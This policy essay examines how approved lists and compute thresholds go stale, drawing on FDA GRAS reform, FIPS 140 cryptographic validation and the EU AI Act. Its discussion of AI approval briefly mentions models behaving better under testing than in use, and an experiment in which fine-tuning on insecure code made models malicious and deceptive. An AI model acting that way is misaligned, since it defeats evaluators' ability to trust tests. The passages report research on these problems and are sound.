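Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told FDA in March 2025 to look for a way to end unreported GRAS findings. FDA published its proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), on 11 August 2026. The proposal would require companies to notify FDA of their GRAS findings for both human and animal food.

There are seven exceptions, which Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) sets out. A company would not need to send a notice if:

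- FDA has already issued a "no questions" letter that covers the use;
- FDA's regulations list or affirm the substance as GRAS for that use;
- it is a natural food ingredient that people widely ate before 1958, or a close variant of a use that FDA has affirmed without specific limits;
- FDA has already considered it in another established process, such as its consultations on genetically engineered plants or cultured meat;
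- people would consume so little of it that FDA has exempted the use from regulation;
- it is a packaging chemical with its own valid notification from the same supplier;
- it was already on sale, and a company has sent FDA a short "streamlined" submission about it.

The last exception matters most for existing unreported substances. It grandfathers older products by exempting them from most of the requirements for newer ones.

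| | Full GRAS notice | Streamlined submission |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | Any without an exception | Those on sale before the rule takes effect |
| Contents | Identity, manufacture, exposure, reasons for the safety finding, list of supporting data | Name, uses, amounts, proof of earlier sale |
| Timing | Required from 18 months after the rule takes effect | Within one year of the rule taking effect |
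| What FDA does | Decides within 45 days whether to file it, then reviews it for 180 to 360 days | Posts it on a public list without reviewing its safety |
| Number FDA expects | About 99 more each year | About 6,740 in total |

A company could sell a new ingredient before sending the notice and while FDA reviews it. FDA has not proposed any penalty for sending nothing. It would only consider a missing notice when choosing which substances to review after they are on the market. A missing notice would not make the food illegal, although FDA could still act if it later decided that the ingredient wasn't GRAS.

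The proposal would make it harder for a company to withdraw a notice and carry on as before. Currently, a company can ask FDA to stop evaluating its notice without consequence. Under the proposed rule, if FDA stopped evaluating a notice, the company would be treated as not having notified the agency, and it would have to mention the earlier notice in any later streamlined submission.

Ronholm and Hansen (2026), of the consumer group Consumer Reports, give the most detailed criticism in *A Regulatory Mirage*. They object that companies would not have to send safety data for the roughly 1,000 secret substances already in food. FDA would learn an ingredient's name and uses, but it would still have to prove a problem before it could act. They also expect companies to rush new ingredients onto the market to qualify for the short form. They seem to put the cut-off a year after the rule takes effect,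 but that is the deadline for filing, and the substance must be on sale before the effective date. Companies still have plenty of time, since Reynolds and colleagues don't expect a final rule before 2027.

It is hard to say whether the rule would have prevented the tara flour illnesses, because the company could have sold the flour before sending the notice. But scientists at FDA or elsewhere would have had a chance to read the safety case and see what was missing, and once people fell ill, investigators would have had a file to start from.

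FDA officials defended the proposal again at a webinar on 15 October, saying it would give the agency and the public a clearer picture while preserving the exemption from approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). The public can comment until 9 December 2026. Notices remain voluntary until FDA issues a final rule.

### Can FDA require notices at all?

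FDA's legal position helps explain why the rule is lenient when no notice is filed. Congress gave FDA the power to approve food additives but excluded GRAS substances from the definition. The law does not expressly allow FDA to require notices about those substances. FDA acknowledged this in 2016 but reserved its position on the wider question, according to Food Safety Magazine (2026).

FDA now argues that the power to require notices is implied. It has a duty to keep unapproved additives out of food, and it can't tell whether a substance is an unapproved additive or a genuine GRAS ingredient if it doesn't know the substance exists. It also has a general power to write rules for the efficient enforcement of food law. On this view, a notice only helps enforce a ban Congress has already passed.

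Opponents can reply that Congress has considered bills to require notices but has not enacted them, as Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) notes. They can also quote FDA's 2016 statement. Judges used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court has ended that practice, so FDA would have to persuade a court that its reading is the best one. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) expects a significant legal challenge. The court that upheld the voluntary system did not have to decide whether FDA could make it compulsory.

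Ronholm and Hansen argue that FDA has more power than it claims. They cite a legal analysis that finds FDA could require safety review before sale. But FDA's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, has said that formal approval would take an act of Congress. FDA asks Congress for that power in its budget request for 2027.

FDA's argument seems reasonable for a simple notice, but it gets weaker as the consequences of not sending one get heavier. If FDA declared food illegal merely because a company had sent no notice, the requirement would look a lot like the approval system that Congress exempted GRAS substances from. The proposal's mild consequences are its main weakness, but they may also give it a chance of surviving in court.

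Congress could settle the matter. A bill from Republican Senator Roger Marshall would ban food containing any GRAS substance missing from a new FDA list, turning the GRAS system into a real allowlist. Senate Democrats have proposed that FDA review all GRAS substances. But Gibson Dunn noted in August that none of the GRAS bills had support from both parties. Some states have acted on their own. New York's legislature has passed a bill requiring companies to disclose their safety evidence. The governor had not yet signed it on 10 August, when CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group, urged her to.

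### The case for self-certification

The usual defence of self-certification is that food companies constantly make small changes, such as using a familiar starch in a new kind of sauce, and an agency that had to approve each one would have less time for the ingredients that might hurt someone. FDA made a similar argument in 2016 for using notices instead of petitions, saying that a lighter procedure would let it evaluate more substances, including more important ones. Self-certification is also fast, and a delay can keep out a better ingredient, such as a safer preservative, as it can with sunscreens.

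Staffing is a serious constraint. FDA has filed about 50 GRAS notices a year on average and expects roughly three times as many under the new rule. It would also have to process the streamlined submissions, and it estimates that checking and posting them would cost about $23 million, even though nobody would assess their safety. Reynolds and colleagues point to well-documented staff cuts in FDA's food programme. Masterson (2026), in *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*, reports that industry critics also worry about the shortage and fear that a compulsory notice will come to work like an approval. For example, a large retailer might refuse any ingredient without a "no questions" letter, so a backlog at FDA would keep products off the shelves even if the rule allowed companies to sell them before FDA responded.

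Critics can answer most of this without asking FDA to approve every starch. The trivial cases are the easiest to exempt, and the proposal exempts many of them. A notice isn't very expensive either. FDA estimates that preparing one takes 180 hours, or roughly $12,000 at the wages it assumes, excluding new studies and the cost of translation. A company that has honestly concluded that its ingredient is GRAS should already have the public data and the reasoning in its files. If it needs new studies to write the notice, it probably shouldn't be selling the ingredient yet.

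The point about staff is harder to answer, because compulsory notification does little for safety if FDA can't read the notices. FDA would publish them, so outsiders could read some, and consumer groups showed with Red No. 3 that they can force a decision by petitioning. But companies could withhold some unpublished safety data if they explained how experts could generally recognise an ingredient as safe without seeing that data. Ronholm and Hansen reasonably object that this defeats independent review.

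### No notice, no independence, no later check

People often use "the GRAS loophole" to refer to three separate defects, and no single reform could fix all three. A system can have any one of them without the others.

Tara flour is an example of missing notice. Neither FDA nor anyone else outside the company could question a safety finding they had never seen. This is the easiest defect to fix, because a company only has to report what it has already decided. The 2026 proposal mainly addresses this defect, and it would work for companies that comply. A company with something to hide might still stay silent, because reporting would certainly draw attention, while silence would carry only a small chance of extra scrutiny.

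Disclosure doesn't guarantee an independent review, as flavourings show. FEMA publishes its panel's findings, and FDA includes most of the substances in its public inventory, but the panel belongs to the manufacturers' association. An independent review would require someone without a stake in the outcome to choose the experts or make the decision. The proposal leaves both to the company, though FDA would read more of the reasoning.

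A safety finding can go out of date even if it was honest and public. A company may certify an ingredient for one kind of snack bar, and ten years later people may be eating it in dozens of products while new studies raise doubts. Neither the company nor FDA has to review the finding by a fixed date. Ending self-certification would not fix this, because ingredients that FDA approved itself have the same problem, as BHA showed. Under the proposal, FDA could revise or withdraw a "no questions" letter, and it plans to use the streamlined submissions to decide which older substances to re-examine. But it has proposed no timetable, and it would have to choose among thousands of entries that give a name, a use and an amount but no safety data.

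## How far the comparison with AI holds

Written out in steps, the argument from food dyes and sunscreens to AI rules has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A list records a judgment that someone made on the evidence of its date.
2. The judgment ages as products and knowledge change.
3. Updating the list costs the regulator more than waiting.
4. Companies look for cheaper routes to market.
5. AI rules share these features.
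6. So AI rules will go stale, or companies will avoid them, unless someone designs the rules differently.

People who rely on lists tend to forget that a list records a past judgment. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) says that a security certificate shows which version and configuration an evaluator examined, not whether the product is secure today.

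Some safety judgments stay sound much longer than others. A 1958 decision that vinegar is safe still holds, but the old assumption that sunscreen stays on the skin turned out to be wrong. A list of familiar, slow-changing things can go unreviewed for decades with little harm.

Whether updating a list is more of a burden than waiting depends on who wants the change. FDA took Red No. 3 out of food after a petition required an answer, and it listed bemotrizinol after a company found a reason to pay for the tests. For AI, the American procedure looks slow. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the US could restrict dangerous models, describes the steps. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final text. Together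 these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time the agency spends on drafting and on answering comments. If the agency wants to ask ten or more developers the same questions, it also needs approval for the questionnaire. The study says this can take up to 208 days, although the steps it lists add up to 268.

Most of these figures are upper limits, and agencies can skip the comment period for good cause. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 GAO survey in which agencies issued about a third of rules without advance notice. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from all three procedures. The burden of updating therefore depends partly on which procedures Congress chooses to require.

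Companies take cheaper routes when the law allows them, as food makers did with GRAS. Sunscreen makers had no such route, and their list stalled.

The doubtful claim is that AI rules share these features, because most of the AI rules described so far don't decide which products may be sold. An outdated computation threshold, for example, puts duties on the wrong models but doesn't keep any of them off the market. The comparison best fits proposals to license frontier models the way the FDA licenses drugs.

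### Where models differ from chemicals

A chemical has a fixed identity. Bemotrizinol stayed the same molecule throughout its long wait, so years of use abroad still had some bearing on it. An AI model is much less stable. Its developer can retrain it, and a customer can fine-tune it or connect it to new software, and any of these changes may alter what it can do. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) add in *An FDA for AI?* that this makes evidence hard to pool. FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but an incident with one version of a model may be poor evidence about another. Staleness is therefore a worse problem for AI, since an entry for a model can go out of date when the model changes as well as when knowledge does.

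A model's hazard depends on its tools and users, which critics also raise as an objection to the comparison. A chemical's hazard depends on how it is used too, and regulators deal with that through conditions of use, such as the 6% limit on bemotrizinol. These conditions work only if someone can write them down and check them. A laboratory can measure the percentage of a filter in a lotion, but nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model. The businesses that deploy a model also tend to know less about it than the developer does. The comparison therefore still holds, but conditions of use, one of the regulator's more useful methods, will work less well for AI.

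The small number of frontier developers is the best reason to hope that AI regulators will do better than FDA. FDA had only a few reviewers for a vast number of nonprescription drugs, and it still doesn't know how many GRAS ingredients exist. An AI regulator would at least know which companies to contact. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval systems may depend on having few companies to regulate. They also argue that drug makers have a strong incentive to behave well in front of FDA because they will need its approval for their next product. The same would presumably apply to AI developers.

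A short list of companies can still mean a lot of work. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The list could also grow if training gets cheaper, or if small firms learn to make significant changes to other companies' models. This difference weakens the comparison, though perhaps only for a while.

An AI model is much harder to remove from use once its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can copy them. The FDA could give food companies two years to stop using Red No. 3 and expect the dye to disappear from shops. No regulator could recall every copy of a published model, and striking it from a list would affect only people who obey the list. Most of the protection would therefore have to come before release, which gives a cautious regulator a good reason to delay approval.

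By contrast, a developer can switch off a model within hours if it stays on the developer's servers. That is faster than any food recall, but it wouldn't stop a copy that someone had already stolen. Carpenter and Ezell worry about theft even for models that never reach the market, whereas a failed drug simply goes unused.

Finally, AI changes within months, which makes staleness worse. Bemotrizinol was still a good sunscreen filter after waiting 21 years, but a frontier model that waited even two would probably be obsolete. On the other hand, evaluators can test a model in days or weeks, while toxicology studies that follow animals into old age can take years. With tests that measure the right things, a regulator could in principle review models far more often than FDA reviews ingredients.

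### What approval would need

Carpenter and Ezell think such tests are largely missing. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA, and in their paper he and Ezell ask whether the same system could work for frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

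With drugs, regulators mostly know what can go wrong. For example, they know to look for liver damage, they have standard ways to measure it, and trials are often large enough to estimate how common it is. With frontier AI, people can name some possible harms but can't say how likely they are, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Testers often use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators run on financial institutions. The stress tests done before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does in use.

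The regulator also has to know that the tests happened, and that a new product exists. Drug companies register their trials, and insurers are unlikely to pay for a drug that nobody has approved. AI developers are often reluctant to share information about their models, and what they document is inconsistent. Owners of large data centres could report big training runs, but smaller modifications are harder to spot. A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules, so Carpenter and Ezell think that approval would need some international coordination. Even FDA struggles to enforce its demands. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

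Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the two greatest obstacles to an approval system for AI, but they don't conclude that one is impossible. In 1906, American drug law gave regulators no general power to block a new drug. It began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Lighter AI rules, such as a duty to report incidents, could build up knowledge in the same way. But drug regulation took 56 years to develop this far, and Carpenter and Ezell admit that a severe AI accident could happen before regulators have learned enough.

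The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, drew on a group of experts for its study *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The study's first lesson is to test both whether a product works and whether it is safe, because otherwise nobody can tell if the benefits justify the risks. This also matters for allowlists that are slow to update, since a regulator that has never measured a product's benefits can't say what people lose when it is delayed. Measuring benefits is harder for AI because developers of general-purpose systems seldom make specific, testable claims.

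The group also valued FDA for the information it makes public. Companies have to do research and hand over their records. FDA publishes much of this, keeps a database of side effects and runs its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the company's. The last lesson is that doctors, insurers and whistleblowers catch problems that FDA misses. AI has few such outside checks, and the people a system affects, such as job applicants, often have no say in whether it is used on them. In this respect AI is closer to food additives than to drugs, since people eat additives without needing a prescription.

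### An approved list of software

The US government has long kept an approved list of software (and some hardware), so the comparison with AI doesn't rest on chemicals alone. The list covers cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, sign it and generate keys. An accredited laboratory tests each module against a standard called FIPS 140, and a programme run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews the result. If a federal agency needs encryption, it has to use a validated module. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data protected by anything else as unencrypted. A listing lasts five years, or two if the module went through a faster interim process.

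This list should be easier to run than one for AI models. Encryption mostly has right answers, so a laboratory can feed a module known inputs and check its outputs against the correct ones. No one has a comparable set of correct outputs for a general-purpose AI model.

A certificate covers only a particular version of a module in the environments where the laboratory tested it. If the maker fixes a flaw in a validated module, the old certificate may not cover the new version until the maker goes back through validation. A patch elsewhere on the machine can cause the same problem, since patching can change the environment in which the module runs, as NIST warns. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) gives the example of running an unchanged module on an operating system kernel that the laboratory didn't test. Yet the government also tells agencies to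 install patches promptly.

Validation is slow. On sec-certs, a website that tracks certificates, the page *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* shows an Intel module that spent at least 341 days on NIST's list of modules in process, 250 of them waiting for the review to start. It reached the last stage in May 2026. Another page, *FortiAP Access Points with FortiAP 7.4*, shows a module that had been on the list for at least 348 days as of that month and still wasn't finished. These are only two examples, but neither figure includes the laboratory testing that comes first. NIST says that vendors, laboratories and the programme itself don't have enough staff for the number and complexity of modules. Kent, Fussell and colleagues, in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, also attribute the delays to faster software releases and describe a project to automate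 some of the work.

New algorithms are slow to get onto the list, much as with sunscreens. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Its validated version came about 19 months later, in November 2026. By December, Hurst found that only 23 of 854 records under the current standard covered either algorithm, although browsers outside regulated settings were already using this kind of encryption.

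### The September 2026 deadline

NIST began accepting modules under a newer version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020. Certificates under the old one, FIPS 140-2, could stay active until 21 September 2026 at the latest. Many replacements still weren't ready in July 2026. FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies, reported that 285 modules were in review and another 234 were in laboratory testing, compared with 614 full certifications.

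The deadline apparently stood, since *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), published that day, describes the old certificates as moving to "Historical" status. Agencies could keep using historical modules in existing systems, but not in new ones. If NIST had revoked the certificates, agencies would have had to stop using the modules altogether.

FedRAMP let cloud providers switch to a module with a new certificate, stay on the historical one, or move early to a replacement still waiting for approval. It refused to recommend an option. Providers that chose either of the last two had to track an open vulnerability, whether or not anyone had found a flaw in the code. The old modules were as secure on 22 September as the day before, so the deadline mainly pushed people to move to the newer standard, and the approval backlog prevented some of them from doing so.

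### The listed version or the patched one?

Users are probably safer with the patched version in most cases. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) points out that some of the most notorious security flaws have been in cryptographic software. One was Heartbleed, which let attackers read secrets from the memory of web servers. Once a flaw like this is public, attackers know where to look. A patch may introduce a new flaw, but attackers have to find it before they can use it.

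FedRAMP (2025) made this official policy for cloud services. When a provider can't use a module that is both validated and free of known flaws, FedRAMP generally prefers an unvalidated module without known flaws to a validated one with them. It argues that the risk from a known flaw can outweigh the assurance from validation, especially if the patched module is based on a validated one. Many patches also don't change the tested functions. This judgment about likely risks seems right, though it doesn't rest on a count of breaches.

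The listed version may still be safer if the provider has already blocked the flaw another way, or if the update replaces a lot of mature code with code that nobody outside the company has tested. Providers that choose the patched version must also keep evidence that each major version goes to NIST's programme within six months of release. The list therefore still matters, but providers no longer have to wait for it before patching.

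The policy also deals with two ways of getting around the list. If unvalidated encryption counts as no encryption, a provider may leave some data unencrypted, and FedRAMP says it wants to avoid creating that incentive. The policy also bans vague labels such as "FIPS compliant", which a company can give itself without a certificate.

At least one supplier changed its practice in response. In August 2025, Bouncy Castle, which makes encryption libraries, began offering patched releases of its validated modules. It told customers that installing them wouldn't break compliance as long as the cryptographic functions stayed the same (Bouncy Castle, 2025). This condition is stricter than FedRAMP's, since FedRAMP usually prefers the update even when those functions change. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) still allows patched modules and requires providers to document which kind of module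 they use.

An AI regulator should be more careful about copying this policy. A programmer can often show that a patch did not change the rest of a module, but retraining a model to fix one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code, and the models sometimes became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A developer that retrains a model to fix a fault would have to repeat a broad set of tests before anyone could say the new version was safer than the one on the list.

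## Compute thresholds and why they drift

An approved list needs a new judgment for each version of a model, while a compute threshold needs only one number. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains why thresholds appealed to lawmakers. Models trained with more computation generally make fewer errors and can do more, so the amount of computation is a rough guide to ability, which is in turn a rough guide to danger. Computation can also be measured, so it isn't a matter of opinion. And since large training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

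Large runs are hard to hide too, because they need a lot of chips and electricity. But regulators rely on the totals developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical way to check those totals.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told agencies to collect reports from developers above a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, uses the same figure. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> and counts more of the computation, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

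No known model had reached the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> when Biden signed the order, so that threshold applied only to future models. The EU's threshold also covered existing models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Biden's order also set a much lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since a specialised model can be dangerous at a smaller scale.

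All these rules use computation as a stand-in for danger. Governance misspecification occurs when a stand-in stops tracking the rule's purpose. The Delaney clause failed in this way once tumours in rats were no longer a reliable sign of danger to people. Misspecification differs from ossification, because a regulator that updates its threshold every year can still move it in the wrong direction.

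### A line that has to fall

Suppose a legislature wants a rule to cover every model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Developers currently need C operations to train such a model, so the legislature sets the threshold at C. If better training methods and data then cut the computation needed by a factor of g each year, developers will need only C/g<sup>t</sup> operations after t years. The threshold has to fall to the same figure, or the rule will miss dangerous models trained with fewer than C operations.

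With g = 3, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> set in 2023 would have to fall to 10<sup>25</sup>/27, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, by 2026. That value of g comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates vary widely.

The best current estimate of algorithmic progress is probably about 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Anson Ho gave it in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computation behind AI models. Tadepalli pools four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and gets about 2.5×. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds only 1.6× for models of the same size with the same data. The highest of these estimates, 16× to 60× for 2023 to 2025, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research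 Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

| Estimate | g per year | Where a 10<sup>25</sup> line from 2023 should be in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 6.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> (3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 10<sup>22</sup> (1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 8 × 10<sup>19</sup>) |
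| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 4.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

These estimates partly measure different things. Gundlach's estimate leaves out improvements in training data, which Ho thinks may explain most of the recent gains. Tadepalli mainly wanted to know how fast AI gets cheaper to run, so the most important of the four estimates concerns the computation used to run models, not to train them. MIRI's estimate tracks whichever model reaches each level of ability with the least training computation. That is close to what a regulator needs, since a threshold has to catch the smallest dangerous model, but Ho warns that trends of this kind often rest on a handful of models. Ho's estimate covers all training computation, including the later stages, so it best fits the EU's way of counting.

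This estimate is still a guess, because developers often don't publish their compute totals and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long. Some of the statistical assumptions are also doubtful. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic showed that this could have made its estimate of the rate up to nine times too high.

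*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the computation different companies need to reach the same ability varies by up to 61 times. Even a compute threshold that fell exactly on schedule could therefore cover an inefficient developer's model and miss an equally capable one from an efficient developer.

The calculation also assumes that 10<sup>25</sup> marked a dangerous ability in 2023. That is about half the computation OpenAI probably used for GPT-4, which could do little to help anyone build a weapon. To catch a fixed danger, a legislature has to find out which ability is dangerous and then set C at the computation that ability requires.

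If a compute threshold keeps being lowered, it eventually becomes impossible to enforce. The single processor that would need 317 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations would perform 10<sup>22</sup> in only 116 days. A regulator can monitor a few dozen companies with large data centres, but not everyone who has one good processor. *The Closing Window* (2026) also argues that rules based on computation would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

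### A line that has to rise

Suppose instead that the legislature wants to watch only the most advanced models, because new dangers will probably appear there first. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. A threshold set at the frontier in 2023 would therefore have to be 125 times higher by 2026 to stay there, rising from 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.25 × 10<sup>27</sup>. If g is 10, the right threshold for a fixed danger falls tenfold a year, and after three years it is 125,000 times lower than the right threshold for the frontier.

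A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks fall below that threshold but can't rule out. The newest models listed date from mid-2025, so the number is almost certainly higher by now.

In spring 2026, Tech Jack Solutions published conflicting counts of the AI models above the EU AI Act's systemic risk threshold and credited both to Epoch AI. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* put the number at 12 in April, and *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* put it above 30 in May. The number is very unlikely to have doubled in a month, since the 33 models Epoch AI counted all date from mid-2025 or earlier. Those models come from 12 developers, so the April figure may be a count of companies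 instead of models.

Definitions also change the count:

- **Which models qualify.** The April report counted "notable" models. Epoch AI uses that word for models that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, had wide use, cost over a million dollars to develop or mattered historically. It reserves "frontier" for models among the top five by training computation when they came out.
- **What counts as one model.** The list of 33 leaves out fine-tuned versions. Elsewhere Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further.
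- **How sure the estimate is.** Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the rest it works backwards from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model listed at 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> could easily be below the line.

More models will cross the higher American threshold too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure could range from 61 to 528, depending mostly on investment and on how many companies compete near the frontier.

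A compute threshold meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger must fall over time, while one meant to catch only frontier models must rise. A fixed threshold will miss small models that have become dangerous and include large models that are no longer at the frontier.

Training compute seems to be a better indicator of whether a model is at the frontier than of whether it is dangerous. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most progress at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while technical improvements shared by all developers contributed a factor of only 7.5. Technical progress mattered most below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

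A legislature with both aims could set two lines and move them separately. Some proposals for international treaties already have two lines, banning training above the higher one and requiring a licence or monitoring above the lower one. But the lines differ between proposals. In the four that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, the ban starts anywhere from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>.

### What the count leaves out

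The most important omission from both the AI Act's threshold and Biden's is the computation used when someone runs the model. A model can reason at length before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, and both can improve the result without more training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts. The second model would be far below the EU's threshold.

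Even if a developer isn't trying to evade the rule, a customer can pay for more computation months after release, so the model's ability can grow while its training total stays the same. Cost limits this somewhat, since someone has to pay for the extra computation on every question, whereas training is a one-off expense. But that limit offers little protection if a single good answer is enough to do serious harm.

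Training in several stages also weakens the link between training computation and capability. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some improve it more than a twentyfold increase would, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The EU counts the computation used for fine-tuning, but this barely changes the total because these techniques need so little. A company's newest model may have a lower total than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

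A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the computation. Some dangerous models were never large. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. Biden's lower threshold for biological models addressed this problem for only one kind of data.

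### A first filter, and the alternatives

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but reply that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this case in 2024, soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10<sup>26</sup> line. It proposes that developers test every model above the line for dangerous abilities, and that the government restrict only the models found to have them. If the tests find nothing, the government would raise the line. Without a threshold, every new model would need expensive tests, and startups would suffer most.

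This is a good argument for a threshold meant to find new dangers. False alarms only take some testing time, but missed models are a bigger problem. Nobody has to test a model below the threshold, so officials may not learn that the filter has failed until someone gets hurt. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model regardless of its training compute, but someone has to notice the model first. Once tests have found a dangerous ability, a rising threshold no longer helps, because smaller models will soon have the same ability. Transformer's article explicitly sets this case aside.

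The other criteria that people have suggested have their own weaknesses.

| Criterion | When officials can know it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Ignores computation in use |
| Spending on training | Before training | Drifts as chips get cheaper |
| The developer's revenue | At any time | Measures the company, not the model |
| Number of users | After release | Comes too late to prevent early harm |
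| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Costly if every model needs them |

Spending thresholds drift in the same two directions as compute thresholds. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If g is 10, the cost of training a given ability falls about fifteenfold a year, faster than the computation it needs. The cost of frontier training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year, so more of them also exceed a fixed spending threshold over time.

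A revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare small firms, and SB 53 uses one alongside a compute threshold to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Revenue alone would miss a new company that had raised billions but sold nothing. Thresholds based on capability tests come closest to measuring danger itself, but they are only as reliable as the available tests.

Combining criteria can cover some of these gaps. Versions of SB 1047 would have covered models that passed a compute threshold, cost more than a certain amount, or matched the abilities of models above the threshold. Transformer's article calls this "a bit of a fudge", particularly the criterion about matching abilities. That criterion is vague, but it is the only one of the three that would keep working as training methods improve. The European Commission has published studies of two further criteria for the AI Act, a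 model's reach and its high-impact capabilities.

### The Commission's power to move the line

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but lets the Commission decide when that is. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that might call for a change, but it gives no formula and doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let smaller models reach a given ability, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes larger training runs affordable.

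The phrase "state of the art" and the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, both suggest that the threshold should follow the frontier. On that reading, it should have risen by now.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising the compute threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, according to Ansari. The report also proposed regular reviews. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although EU governments and experts had urged one.

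The Commission does not appear to have used the power by early December 2026. Its consolidated text of 27 July still has 10<sup>25</sup>, and Ansari gave the same figure as the one in force in September. A change adopted in December would probably not take effect before spring 2027, because Parliament and the Council would have three months to object.

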